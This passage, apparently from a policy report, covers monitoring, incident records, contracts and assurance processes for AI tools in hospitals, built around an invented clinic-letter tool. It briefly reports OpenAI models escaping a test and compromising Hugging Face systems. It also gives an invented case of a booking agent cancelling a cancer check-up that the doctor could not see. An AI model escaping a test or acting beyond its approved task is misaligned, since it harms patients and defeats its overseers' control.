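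Most of the information is lost before the analyst starts work, and real hospitals lose a lot of it too. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals what they had recorded about a set of harm events among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals responded, covering 266 events. They had no record of 49% of the events in their incident reporting or surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not regard the event as harm, or did not normally record events of that kind.

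HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only five of the 266 events to the authorities, although federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 they had captured.

### Why a falling report rate can hide a rising error rate

Two quarters later, the invented group has extended the tool to more clinics. It now drafts 180,000 letters a quarter, and staff file 45 reports instead of 20. On a dashboard that shows only reports, the risk seems to have more than doubled. On one that divides by exposure, the rate has fallen from 3.3 to 2.5 per 10,000 letters, though a fall that small could be chance. Neither dashboard can establish whether the tool has improved, because

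reports = letters × error rate × share of errors reported,

and the group knows only the reports and the letters.

If staff still report one error in 30, the 45 reports stand for 1,350 errors, and the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. If they now report one in 60, the same reports stand for 2,700 errors, and the rate has risen to 1.5%. The rate has risen if staff report fewer than one error in 40, which could easily happen if, for example, nobody has shown the new clinics how to use the log. In either case the number of errors has more than doubled, so even a falling rate is no reason to do less checking.

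The group can settle the question with its monthly samples. Over the quarter it compares 2,400 drafts with the recordings, and it should find about 18 errors if the rate is 0.75% and about 36 if it is 1.5%. If it finds 36, the board learns that the tool has got worse, although a dashboard with only the report rate would have shown an improvement. The board also learns that the share of errors staff report has halved.

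Reporting can change by much more than this. According to TechTarget, the inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, while the later report put the figure at 49%. A hospital that went from recording 14% of its harm events to 51% would file 3.6 times as many reports with no change in harm. Part of the improvement may come from a wider count, since the 2012 report covered only incident reporting systems and the later one included other surveillance.

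### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Someone who follows AI incidents across a whole country can't take a random sample of letters, and often doesn't know how much people use the tools. Mengesha and colleagues adapted a method from epidemiologists, who face similar gaps when they track a disease.

The analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the invented group, the question might be "Among patients whose letters the tool drafts, how many receive a letter with a material error each quarter?" The word "receive" excludes errors that clinicians correct before signing.

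The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. A direct count from an authoritative source is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, comparing the two trends shows whether harm per use is rising or falling, and places the question in one of four trajectories:

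- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is rising or steady. This calls for urgent attention.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is falling or steady. Existing safeguards may be working, and someone should keep watching.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is rising or steady. The people still exposed need targeted protection.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is falling or steady. Further action may be unnecessary.

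The invented group's exposure has tripled. Its trajectory is mitigating if reporting stayed steady, but escalating if reporting halved. The same 45 reports fit both cases, so without the sample the group should classify the trend as "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases in the data largely cancel out when an analyst compares two periods, but this holds only if the biases stay the same.

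For their main case, they estimated how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. No company publishes this number, so they started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all US chatbot users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated from OpenAI's tests that its default model replied badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They also searched the AI Incident Database for this case.

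Multiplying these month by month gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by about 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. The team assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation then gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

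The "mitigating" classification is weaker than it looks. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad replies, so the whole fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The team also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, and OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. The trend could have been much worse for teenagers, or for users of role-play services such as Character.AI. The word "mitigating" also describes only a direction, so a reader who saw just that word might not realise that there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

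Better records make the method more convincing. US law requires companies to report certain self-driving car crashes, so the share of crashes reported is more likely to have stayed about the same. The national road safety regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to about 5.5, and the simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. However, the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from industry figures.

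In a case about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, the team abstained. The telecoms company Verizon publishes yearly counts of data breaches. The count for financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, which a dashboard for bank executives could easily have displayed as a fall of 57%. For the whole sector, the count rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

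The method compares whole periods, so it can't detect a problem that appears and disappears within one. A hospital would need its daily and monthly checks for that.

### Three summaries from one log

People use the same log to make different decisions. An administrator can pause a tool or find staff for an overdue correction. An insurer needs to calculate the premium, and a regulator may have to order a provider to fix a fault. The table shows what the invented group might send each of them about the quarter with 180,000 letters.

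| Reader | What the reader needs | Extract from the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Decisions to make and overdue actions | Decide by 15 October whether to pause the tool in clinics with interpreters. Two of nine corrections are overdue, one by 40 days; the IT director is responsible for both. |
| Insurer | Frequency, severity and exposure | 180,000 letters; 36 errors in 2,400 sampled drafts; 45 reports; harm to three patients, one of whom spent a night in hospital; one claim |
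| Regulator | Traceable events and corrections | Entry 112: version 4.4, 3 to 6 August; 60 letters with the wrong dose unit; harm to one patient; confirmed cause, 12 August; corrected letters, 14 August |

*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, concludes that boards need to see unusual variation, what managers did about it, and whether that worked. An error rate of 1.5% shows none of these, so the administrators' extract leaves out the rate, although the board should be able to look it up.

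Regulators may want monitoring results as well as reports of events. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a dashboard for the provider's monitoring duty under the Act. It covers technical measures such as error rates and software updates, clinical ones such as late diagnoses and how often doctors override the tool, and organisational ones such as staff training and use outside the approved purpose. The hospital alone has much of this information, so the proposal depends on the contract between the hospital and the provider.

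All three summaries should link to the numbered entries, so that a reader can check, for example, that the three injured patients in the insurer's summary include the one in the regulator's extract. If the risk, finance and legal departments each kept their own count, they would probably disagree about what an incident is, and nobody could reconcile the totals.

### How a dashboard can mislead

The group's average error rate of 1.5% might apply to hardly any of its patients. Suppose 9,000 of the 180,000 letters come from consultations with an interpreter, and 12% of those contain an error, compared with about 0.95% of the others. The average is still 1.5%, but patients who need an interpreter get a draft with an error nearly 13 times as often as other patients.

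*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends that dashboards for AI tools break performance down by group. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a handful of studies that looked at subgroups by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those studies found differences between subgroups in false alarms and in how well predicted risks matched outcomes.

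The threshold for an alert has to suit the tool. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert that triggers when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. For a letter tool that is right 99% of the time, an alert set at ten percentage points would not trigger even if one group had errors in one letter out of ten.

Colours on a dashboard can mislead readers who don't know what they mean. Kuznetsova, Frits and colleagues (2021) examined the patient safety dashboards of ten hospitals affiliated with Harvard in *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards*. Nine used colours to mark good and bad performance, but only seven had a legend, half showed targets, and only two fully defined their measures. Two of these hospitals could therefore both show a green square for infections while counting different infections against different limits.

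The risk ratings on a US government dashboard often differed from those of outside auditors. Federal agencies rate the risk of their own large IT projects on a public website. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made its own assessments of 95 projects. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) reports that the auditors saw more risk than the agency in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13. Forty ratings had not changed during the month of the review, and seven agencies' rating processes did not focus on active risks, such as funding cuts. GAO's assessments were also judgements, and three agencies insisted that their ratings were adequate. But if honest disagreement were the only cause, the auditors should have seen less risk about as often as more. Five years later, GAO again rated some Pentagon projects as riskier than the Pentagon did, according to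 Nextgov's *Pentagon May Be Underestimating IT Investment Risks, GAO Says* (2021).

A colour can mislead even when the dashboard states its threshold. If the invented group coloured the tool red whenever the monthly sample of 800 drafts had more than eight errors, it would be red in about four months out of ten even at a steady error rate of 1%. Managers in the Australian hospitals complained that red flags like these alarmed the board over ordinary variation. Green carries the opposite danger. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* describes how a fixed cut-off puts hospitals above it in a state of "sanctuary", where nobody looks for problems, and those below it in a state of "alarm".

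A control chart avoids some of this by plotting each result against limits that show how much it normally varies, but few boards get one. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, counted 6,287 charts in the board papers of 20 English hospitals, and only 7% were control charts. Ten of the hospitals had sent staff for training, which took 90 minutes for board members and a day for analysts. The share of control charts rose from 7% to 21% in those hospitals and stayed at about 1% in the other ten. The trained hospitals had volunteered, so they may have been keener to begin with. Two of them still had no control charts after the training.

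A count of zero error reports is especially unreliable. Suppose one clinic in the invented group signs 1,500 letters a quarter, its error rate is 1%, and one error in 30 is reported. It would file half a report a quarter on average, and none in about 60% of quarters. If its error rate doubled, it would still file none in 37% of quarters. A dashboard should show such a clinic in grey, with the number of drafts that someone has checked, and use green only for clinics with evidence of good results.

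Too many warnings can be as harmful as too few. The displays Kuznetsova and colleagues examined had an average of 28 measures, and one had 84. If each measure had a 5% false-alarm rate, 84 measures would produce about four false alarms per review on average. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that staff who got frequent alerts from prediction tools often overrode them or switched them off. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* suggests choosing two or three conditions that automatically trigger a review.

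Targets can make the figures less reliable. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the invented group's managers earned a bonus for getting below three reports per 10,000 letters, they would earn it when the figure fell to 2.5, although the tool had got worse. They could bring the figure down without falsifying anything, just by no longer reminding clinicians to use the log. It would be safer to reward quick correction of reported faults, and to set any target for errors on the random sample, which managers can't improve by discouraging reports.

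The same participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get. The letter tool's computers can count outages and response times automatically, but someone has to read drafts to measure the error rate, so outages and response times are likely to displace it on the dashboard.

### Testing whether a dashboard improves decisions

Hospitals have used dashboards for decades, but the evidence that they protect patients is thin. Coiera, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care*, reviewed 70 studies. Of 20 findings on deaths, five showed a decrease and 15 no significant change. Of 21 findings on harm to patients, four showed a decrease, six an increase and 11 no change. Costs fell in 29 of 34 findings, but 16 of those 29 did not report statistical significance. Only six of the 70 studies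 were randomised trials. Most compared the same hospital before and after it introduced a dashboard, and in two the hospital introduced new managers or committees at the same time, which may explain the results. Comparable studies of banks' dashboards are hard to find.

The most instructive trial tested control charts for infections after surgery. In *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021) divided common operations at 29 American community hospitals into 105 groups. They introduced the charts to the groups in random order over three years, while the usual surveillance continued. The charts led to 104 formal investigations, and the usual surveillance alone led to 25. But infections did not fall, with 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without, a difference that chance could explain.

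So better detection did not lead to better care. The investigations did find problems to fix, since 90% of the infections analysed involved at least two departures from a list of ten good practices. Perhaps the hospitals found it harder to change surgeons' habits than to spot the increase. Kudrna and colleagues cite another randomised trial in which control charts were associated with fewer bad surgical outcomes, so the effect probably depends on what staff do after they see the chart.

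The invented group could start with a cheap test of managers' decisions alone. It would show managers data from past quarters whose true error rate is now known, half on the present dashboard and half on a new one that shows reports, letters and the sampled error rate together. For each quarter, a manager would choose to pause the tool, investigate, leave it alone or ask for more data. Some quarters should have too little evidence for any conclusion, to test whether managers recognise this. To detect a rise in the share of right decisions from 60% to 70%, the group would need about 360 decisions on each dashboard, and somewhat more because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar.

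A good result would justify a trial in ordinary use. The 40 hospitals with the letter tool could switch to the new dashboard in random order, as in the infection trial. Reviewers who don't know which dashboard a hospital has would count bad letters rather than reports, as in the proposed trial of near-miss logs. The trial should also record how many days each hospital takes to stop a faulty update, and how often it pauses a tool that is working properly.

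An evaluation of a risk dashboard should also check whether anyone uses it. *Analysis of a Web-Based Dashboard* studied a quality dashboard in eight English clinical services, combining usage records with 148.5 hours of observation on wards and in meetings. It found that use depended partly on the staff and other support each site had for working with data. If a trial introduces a dashboard to hospitals in stages, those still waiting for it should therefore get as much of the analysts' time as those that have it. Otherwise, any improvement might be due to the extra analyst time rather than the dashboard.

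## Who holds the records needed to find the cause?

When a dashboard or a patient's complaint points to a harmful letter, someone has to find out why the tool wrote it. The records that could explain it often belong to several organisations, and people disagree about which of them should be responsible.

One view is that the provider should be responsible because it controls the model. Only the provider can undo a bad update, and it can investigate a fault once for all 40 hospitals that use the invented letter tool. The opposing view makes the hospital responsible because it decides how the tool is used, including the clinics, the letter template and who signs. The hospital is also more likely to learn what happened to the patient. The EU AI Act gives reporting duties to both.

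The invented allergy fault doesn't fit either view well, because it arose from the interaction between the provider's new version and the hospital's letter template. Staff found the cause only because they could still run old recordings through that version. If the provider had already replaced it, staff might have gone on believing that the model could not recognise allergies.

### One letter, five sets of records

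Suppose a doctor in the invented group tells a patient to take a tablet "every other day", but the letter says "every day". The patient takes twice the intended dose for two months, until a blood test reveals the problem.

To produce the letter, the hospital's system sent the recording to the provider's software, which transcribed it, added its own instructions to the transcript and sent both to a language model. One company had developed the model and another ran it on its computers. The model's draft went back to the hospital, where the system put it into a template and the doctor signed the letter.

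| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Changes to the model and the results of its own tests | The consultation, the signed letter and the harm |
| Cloud host | Which model answered, when, and whether the request failed and ran again | What the doctor said, and whether the answer was right |
| Provider | Transcript, instructions, draft and version of the letter tool | Unannounced changes to the model, the doctor's edits and the patient's outcome |
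| Hospital group | Recording, draft, template, signed letter and later blood tests | Transcript, instructions and version of the underlying model |
| Doctor | The draft on the screen, and whatever they remember of the consultation | Everything that happened before the draft appeared |

An investigator can narrow down the cause by comparing the recording, transcript, draft and signed letter in that order. If the word "other" is in the recording but not the transcript, the speech recognition dropped it. If it is in the transcript but not the draft, the fault lies with the language model or the provider's instructions. If it is in the draft but not the letter, the template or the doctor removed it. Without the transcript, the hospital can't tell the first two cases apart. If the language model dropped the word, the investigator also needs the host's or model company's records to learn whether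 the model had recently changed.

An AI tool at a London practice wrongly diagnosed a healthy man with diabetes. A staff member's slip explains why the error stayed in his file, but not why the tool made it. To find that out, an investigator would need the documents the tool received, its instructions and the version of its model.

The NIST report on monitoring describes this division of information as a general problem. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information" about AI systems in use. A model's developer may not know how customers use it unless those customers monitor their use and share what they learn. Logs are also hard to combine when a system's parts run on different computers. These findings show that practitioners encounter the problem, but not how often it prevents an investigation.

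Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution", roughly the ability to trace a model's output after it leaves the developer. The other nine may do more than they publish.

### Tools the hospital does not know about

Sometimes the hospital has hardly any records. According to Rao and colleagues, staff who have an approved AI tool may still use a personal account with another service for some tasks. If a doctor in the invented group pasted notes into a chatbot on a personal phone and copied the reply into a letter, the hospital would have only the letter and would not know that AI had written it. The chatbot's company might have the conversation, but it would have no contract with the hospital and might not be allowed to hand over a private customer's data.

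This also distorts the hospital's figures. If 40 of the 400 clinicians each wrote ten letters a month this way, the exposure figures would omit 400 letters a month, and any errors in them would look like ordinary human mistakes. Blocking chatbots on the hospital's network would not stop staff from using them on their own phones. A better approach might be to ask staff, without threat of punishment, what they use and why the approved tool doesn't meet their needs. An investigator should ask the same question whenever a letter has no matching draft.

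### Contract terms that close the gaps

For approved tools, the hospital can demand the missing records before it signs a contract. Two sets of public-sector clauses can serve as templates. The first, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts for agencies across the federal government, applies when a large language model processes government data. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies may adopt, but it is not an official position.

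GSA published a detailed draft in June 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the final version would take effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, so its terms may differ from the draft's. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the policy as a "deviation", which it can use before formal rulemaking.

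| Term | GSA draft, June 2026 | EU model clauses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a planned material change; 7 days after identifying one that makes outputs worse | No advance notice; new documentation with each substantial modification |
| Version records | A list of all language models used, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets another date | The current version, its relation to earlier ones, and relevant changes |
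| Logs and export | Relevant logs kept for at least 90 days after an incident; data exportable in open formats | Logs kept for the whole contract, then handed to the buyer |
| Incident notice | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | No fixed time |
| Audit | Automated tests by the government at any time | Once a year or after a substantial modification, with staff interviews and site visits |
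| Suspension | The government may suspend use until the contractor fixes performance problems | No separate right, but staff must be able to stop the system safely |

Advance notice is most useful if the buyer can try the new version before it replaces the old one. For the invented hospital group, checking 800 drafts from a new version would take one full-time reader more than three weeks. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA's proposed rules would require access to a successor model alongside the old one for a minimum period. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers also link notice to testing, though they may lack GSA's bargaining power.

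The seven-day notice is weaker than it looks, because the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the decline. A contractor that doesn't measure errors may never identify it. The hospital could easily find the problem first through its own monthly sample.

A hospital would also have to rewrite the incident term. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the 72-hour deadline applies to incidents that affect the handling of government data. That would cover a leak of patients' letters, but probably not a letter with the wrong dose. The hospital could extend the term to any fault that might cause material errors, including those that another customer found first.

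Under the European clauses, the buyer can demand new documentation and an extra audit after a "substantial modification". An unplanned change counts as one if it affects the system's compliance with the contract, and the buyer writes the required accuracy into an annex. If the invented group set a limit of 1.5% of drafts with a material error, an unplanned update that raised the rate to 2% would count. If the annex were vague, the provider could argue that nothing substantial had changed. The buyer pays for an audit, including a reasonable fee to the provider, but owes the provider nothing if the audit finds that the provider broke the contract.

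Both sets of clauses are weakest for the companies furthest from the buyer in the supply chain. The European clause on logs covers only logs that the provider controls, which may exclude the cloud host's. The GSA draft is meant to cover more of these companies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes separate terms for four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. The provider of the invented letter tool would fill the last two roles and would have to pass the relevant terms on to the other companies or get their written assurance that they meet them. But as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* points out, some of those companies may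 have no contract with the government and may not even know that their work supports one.

The draft also lets contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. The provider of the letter tool might claim that its hidden instructions are a trade secret, although they may have made the model drop the word "other". The hospital could agree in advance that an independent assessor may inspect the instructions and report only whether they caused the error.

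The GSA draft exempts language models inside common commercial products, such as word processors. A clerk could therefore use AI in a word processor to change a letter without any of these records being kept.

### When a tool acts through other software

If an AI tool only drafts letters, a clinician can see its mistakes in the text, but the mistakes of an AI agent that books appointments or changes prescriptions end up in other systems. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, together with organisational records such as who had to approve what. They warn that existing agents' memory systems may not be good enough for this.

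In another version of the invented example, the letter tool that can manage bookings cancels a patient's cancer check-up as a duplicate. These records would help to explain why.

| Record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Letter tool, account 7, acting for Dr A |
| Permission | May cancel duplicate bookings; the IT manager added this on 3 May |
| Material read | Two bookings and a referral letter, with copies of each as they stood at the time |
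| Approval | 10:14:03: Dr A approved "tidy up duplicate bookings"; the screen did not list the appointments |
| Action | 10:14:05: request 8812 to cancel the check-up on 9 June |
| Result | 10:14:06: the booking system cancelled the check-up and offered the slot to another patient |

If the log recorded only "approved by Dr A", the doctor would appear to be at fault. The fuller record shows that the doctor could not see which appointments would be cancelled. Finding the cause also depends on the tool having its own account. If it used the doctor's login, the booking system would record that the doctor had personally cancelled the check-up. Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for AI agents are not yet standardised, which makes it harder to trace a tool's actions across organisations.

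The two systems should also record the same request number. If the booking system's clock ran five seconds slow, it would record the cancellation at 10:14:01, two seconds before the approval, and an investigator might conclude that the tool had acted without permission. With the request number, the investigator could match the cancellation to the action that followed the approval.

Contracts can't help everyone an agent affects. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, Hugging Face's own logs might have shown which systems the models reached. But the models' task, their permissions and why they could leave the test would be in OpenAI's records. Even the outside researchers who examined the case had only limited access. An organisation that another company's agent breaks into may have no contract with that company, and so no audit rights.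 It would need the company's cooperation, or a court or authority that could demand the records.

### Full records and patients' privacy

The records that make a letter traceable are also very private. In a year, the invented group would collect 240,000 recordings of patients talking to their doctors. Sharing them may be illegal as well as unwelcome. Rao and colleagues cite a paper warning that companies can't legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

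GSA's draft deals with this by keeping the contractor's staff away from the content. Letson and colleagues explain that the audit logs must track the processing of government data without capturing the data. In the case of the wrong letter, such a log could show that version 4.5 processed a recording at 10:14, but not that the word "other" disappeared. The hospital could keep the missing content under the same request number, but the provider would have to return the transcript with each draft, because otherwise the hospital would never have it.

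There are three common ways to reduce the risk to patients, and each has a different effect on an investigation.

**Redaction** removes names and other identifying details. A redacted record would be enough to investigate the wrong dose, unless the tool had mixed up two patients. Redaction also protects people less than it seems to. If a clinic sees 30 patients a day, with ages spread evenly over 60 years, about 61% of them will be the only patient of their age that day ((59/60)²⁹). Someone who knew a patient's age and the date and place of the appointment could often find the right record. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

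**Short retention** limits how much a thief could steal, but it also destroys evidence. Suppose errors come to light after 60 days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. The share found while the records still exist is then

1 − *e*^(−*t*/60),

where *t* is the number of days the hospital keeps them. It would be 39% with 30 days, 78% with 90 and 95% with 180. The patient with the double dose had a blood test after two months, so a 30-day limit would have erased the recording. In the Leeds project, the monitoring platform's 30-day limit cost the researchers one site's results. The 90 days in GSA's draft, which PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) describes, apply to logs that are relevant to an incident. They don't help if the contractor deleted the logs before anyone noticed the incident.

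**Controlled access** keeps the full record but restricts who can open it. The hospital could log every access, require two named people to approve each request, and have outside experts examine the material on its premises. This preserves the most evidence, but a breach would expose more patients, and the hospital must trust the people with access.

The invented group could combine these by deleting recordings after 180 days and keeping the transcript, draft, signed letter and version numbers for longer under controlled access. A year later, an investigator could still check whether the language model had dropped a word from the transcript, but not whether the transcript itself was accurate. The group would have to export its records before the contract ended, because a contract may require the contractor to delete data at that point, as GSA's draft does for government data.

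### Where the missing records usually lie

Nobody appears to have measured which records investigators lack most often. Handley and colleagues found that many American reports on AI devices lacked the information needed to judge the AI's role, but they did not identify who could have supplied it.

A useful study would review about 100 investigated incidents and list each record the investigators needed, who should have held it, and, if they did not get it, why. The remedy depends on the reason. If nobody made the record, the tool needs better logging. If someone deleted it, the contract needs a longer retention period. If the holder refused to share it, the hospital needs stronger access rights, and if nobody could match it to the right letter, the systems need a shared request number. If the study found that model companies or hosts held the missing record in half of 100 incidents, that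 estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

The study would have to include incidents that investigators closed without finding a cause, or it would miss those with the worst gaps in their records. It should also check whether the hospital ever asked the provider for the missing record, since a hospital could blame the provider for withholding something it never requested.

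The case for making providers obtain the missing records would be stronger if model companies and cloud hosts held most of them, because providers have the contracts with those companies. If most were the hospitals' own, such as overwritten drafts or old letter templates, new duties on providers would leave most of the incidents with missing records unexplained.

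## What should an assurance process include?

An institution can prevent most gaps in its records before a tool enters service, while it can still decide which records to keep, who reads them and who may stop the tool. An assurance process sets the order of those decisions. Its steps date back to at least 2022, when Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues listed a register of AI systems, a defined use, version control, performance monitoring and health checks in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. They developed their model with companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. Since then, the US government has made some of these steps compulsory for its own agencies, and inspectors have begun to check them.

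### What three frameworks ask of deployers

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) is voluntary and suits any organisation that develops or uses AI. Federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises how agencies work. The table compares both with the guidance on model risk that US bank supervisors revised in April 2026.

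| | NIST framework | OMB memorandum | Bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on federal agencies | Not binding |
| Coverage | Any AI system | Strictest for "high-impact" uses; excludes national security systems | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Test before use | In conditions like those of real use | Required, even if the agency can only send queries and observe the answers | Examine the design and compare output with outcomes |
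| Monitoring | Plan it, with roles and a frequency | Tests and periodic human review, to detect changes in the tool, its data or its context | Check performance as products, customers and markets change |
| Reviewer | Experts who did not build the tool, or outside assessors | Someone in the agency who did not help develop it | Experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed |
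| Stopping | Make someone responsible for switching off a tool that does not work as intended | Stop any high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices | Get the model changed where necessary |

All three call for testing, review by someone other than the developer, and monitoring that continues after the tool is in use. They differ most in the consequences of doing none of this. A hospital can ignore NIST's framework without penalty, but an agency that ignores the memorandum is supposed to stop using the tool.

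Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to services. OMB requires seven minimum practices for such uses: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The memorandum does not set an error limit, a sample size or a monitoring interval, so an agency could comply by reading 50 outputs a year, although a sample that small would rarely reveal that the error rate had doubled.

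The memorandum still seems to be in force. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, inspectors were auditing against it in September, and no replacement has appeared.

### Thirteen steps for the letter tool

The table applies the whole process to the invented hospital group's letter tool, with one decision and one record for each step.

| Step | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|
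| 1. Inventory | List "drafting clinic letters" as a use of its own | Provider, version, clinics and start date |
| 2. Risk grading | High, because family doctors prescribe from the letters | A signed reason that describes a realistic harm |
| 3. Named owner | The medical director answers for the tool; the clinical safety officer runs the checks | Both names, their deputies, and the dates they accepted |
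| 4. Purpose and limits | No use with interpreters until the tool passes a separate test | A statement of use that clinicians see when they open a draft |
| 5. Local baseline test | Go ahead after ten material errors in 1,000 trial drafts | The errors by type, with the version tested |
| 6. Monitoring plan | Compare 800 random drafts a month with the recordings | The measures, dates and people responsible |
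| 7. Alarm threshold | 13 errors in a month | The threshold and its expected false-alarm rate, dated before the first sample |
| 8. Incident response | Copy the evidence before anyone changes the system | A numbered entry in the incident log |
| 9. Authority to suspend | The safety officer may stop the tool without asking anyone | The signed authority, and the time and reason for each suspension |
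| 10. Fallback | Return to dictation, and keep licences for all 400 clinicians | The result of a practice day every six months |
| 11. Change control | No new version or letter template without a test | The version, the test result and who approved it |
| 12. Independent review | An outside assessor checks the process every year | The report and the group's written reply |
| 13. Retirement | Withdraw the tool after two quarters without a saving in time | A list of every letter it drafted, and any open incidents |

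The order matters because each step depends on earlier ones. For example, the group can't choose a threshold before it has a baseline, and the safety officer won't dare suspend the tool if clinicians have nothing to use instead.

### Finding the tools and grading the risk

US auditors have found agencies struggling to keep a complete inventory of their AI tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that the IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. The public could not see 65 of them because they were too sensitive or exempt as research. According to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*, GAO found that even the internal list omitted several AI tools bought to help build criminal cases.

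A gap in an AI inventory can lead to a dispute over risk, as happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and identified no high-impact uses. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that in September the agency's inspector general found an unlisted pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

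OMB tells agencies to presume that detecting fraud against government services is a high-impact use of AI. But the presumption applies only if the output is a principal basis for the agency's action, and managers can argue that a flag only tells an investigator where to look. This argument is weak if investigators rarely look at unflagged loans, since the model's flags then determine who comes under suspicion. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can also be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

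A low grade saves a lot of work, so institutions have an incentive to choose one. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency regraded a records-management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The new grades may well be right, because an assistant used only to tidy emails doesn't need seven safeguards. But staff can use the same assistant to summarise a meeting or to compare job applicants, so one grade for the whole product makes little sense.

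Recruitment shows how narrow a category can become. OMB's list includes "pre-employment screening", but in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026).

OMB guards against conveniently low grades mainly by requiring documentation. An official who decides that a use on the list is not actually high-impact must explain why in writing, the agency must normally publish a summary, and its chief AI officer can overrule the decision. The invented hospital group could also have the outside assessor regrade a few tools each year, chosen at random from those with low grades.

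### A baseline for the tool and for the old way of working

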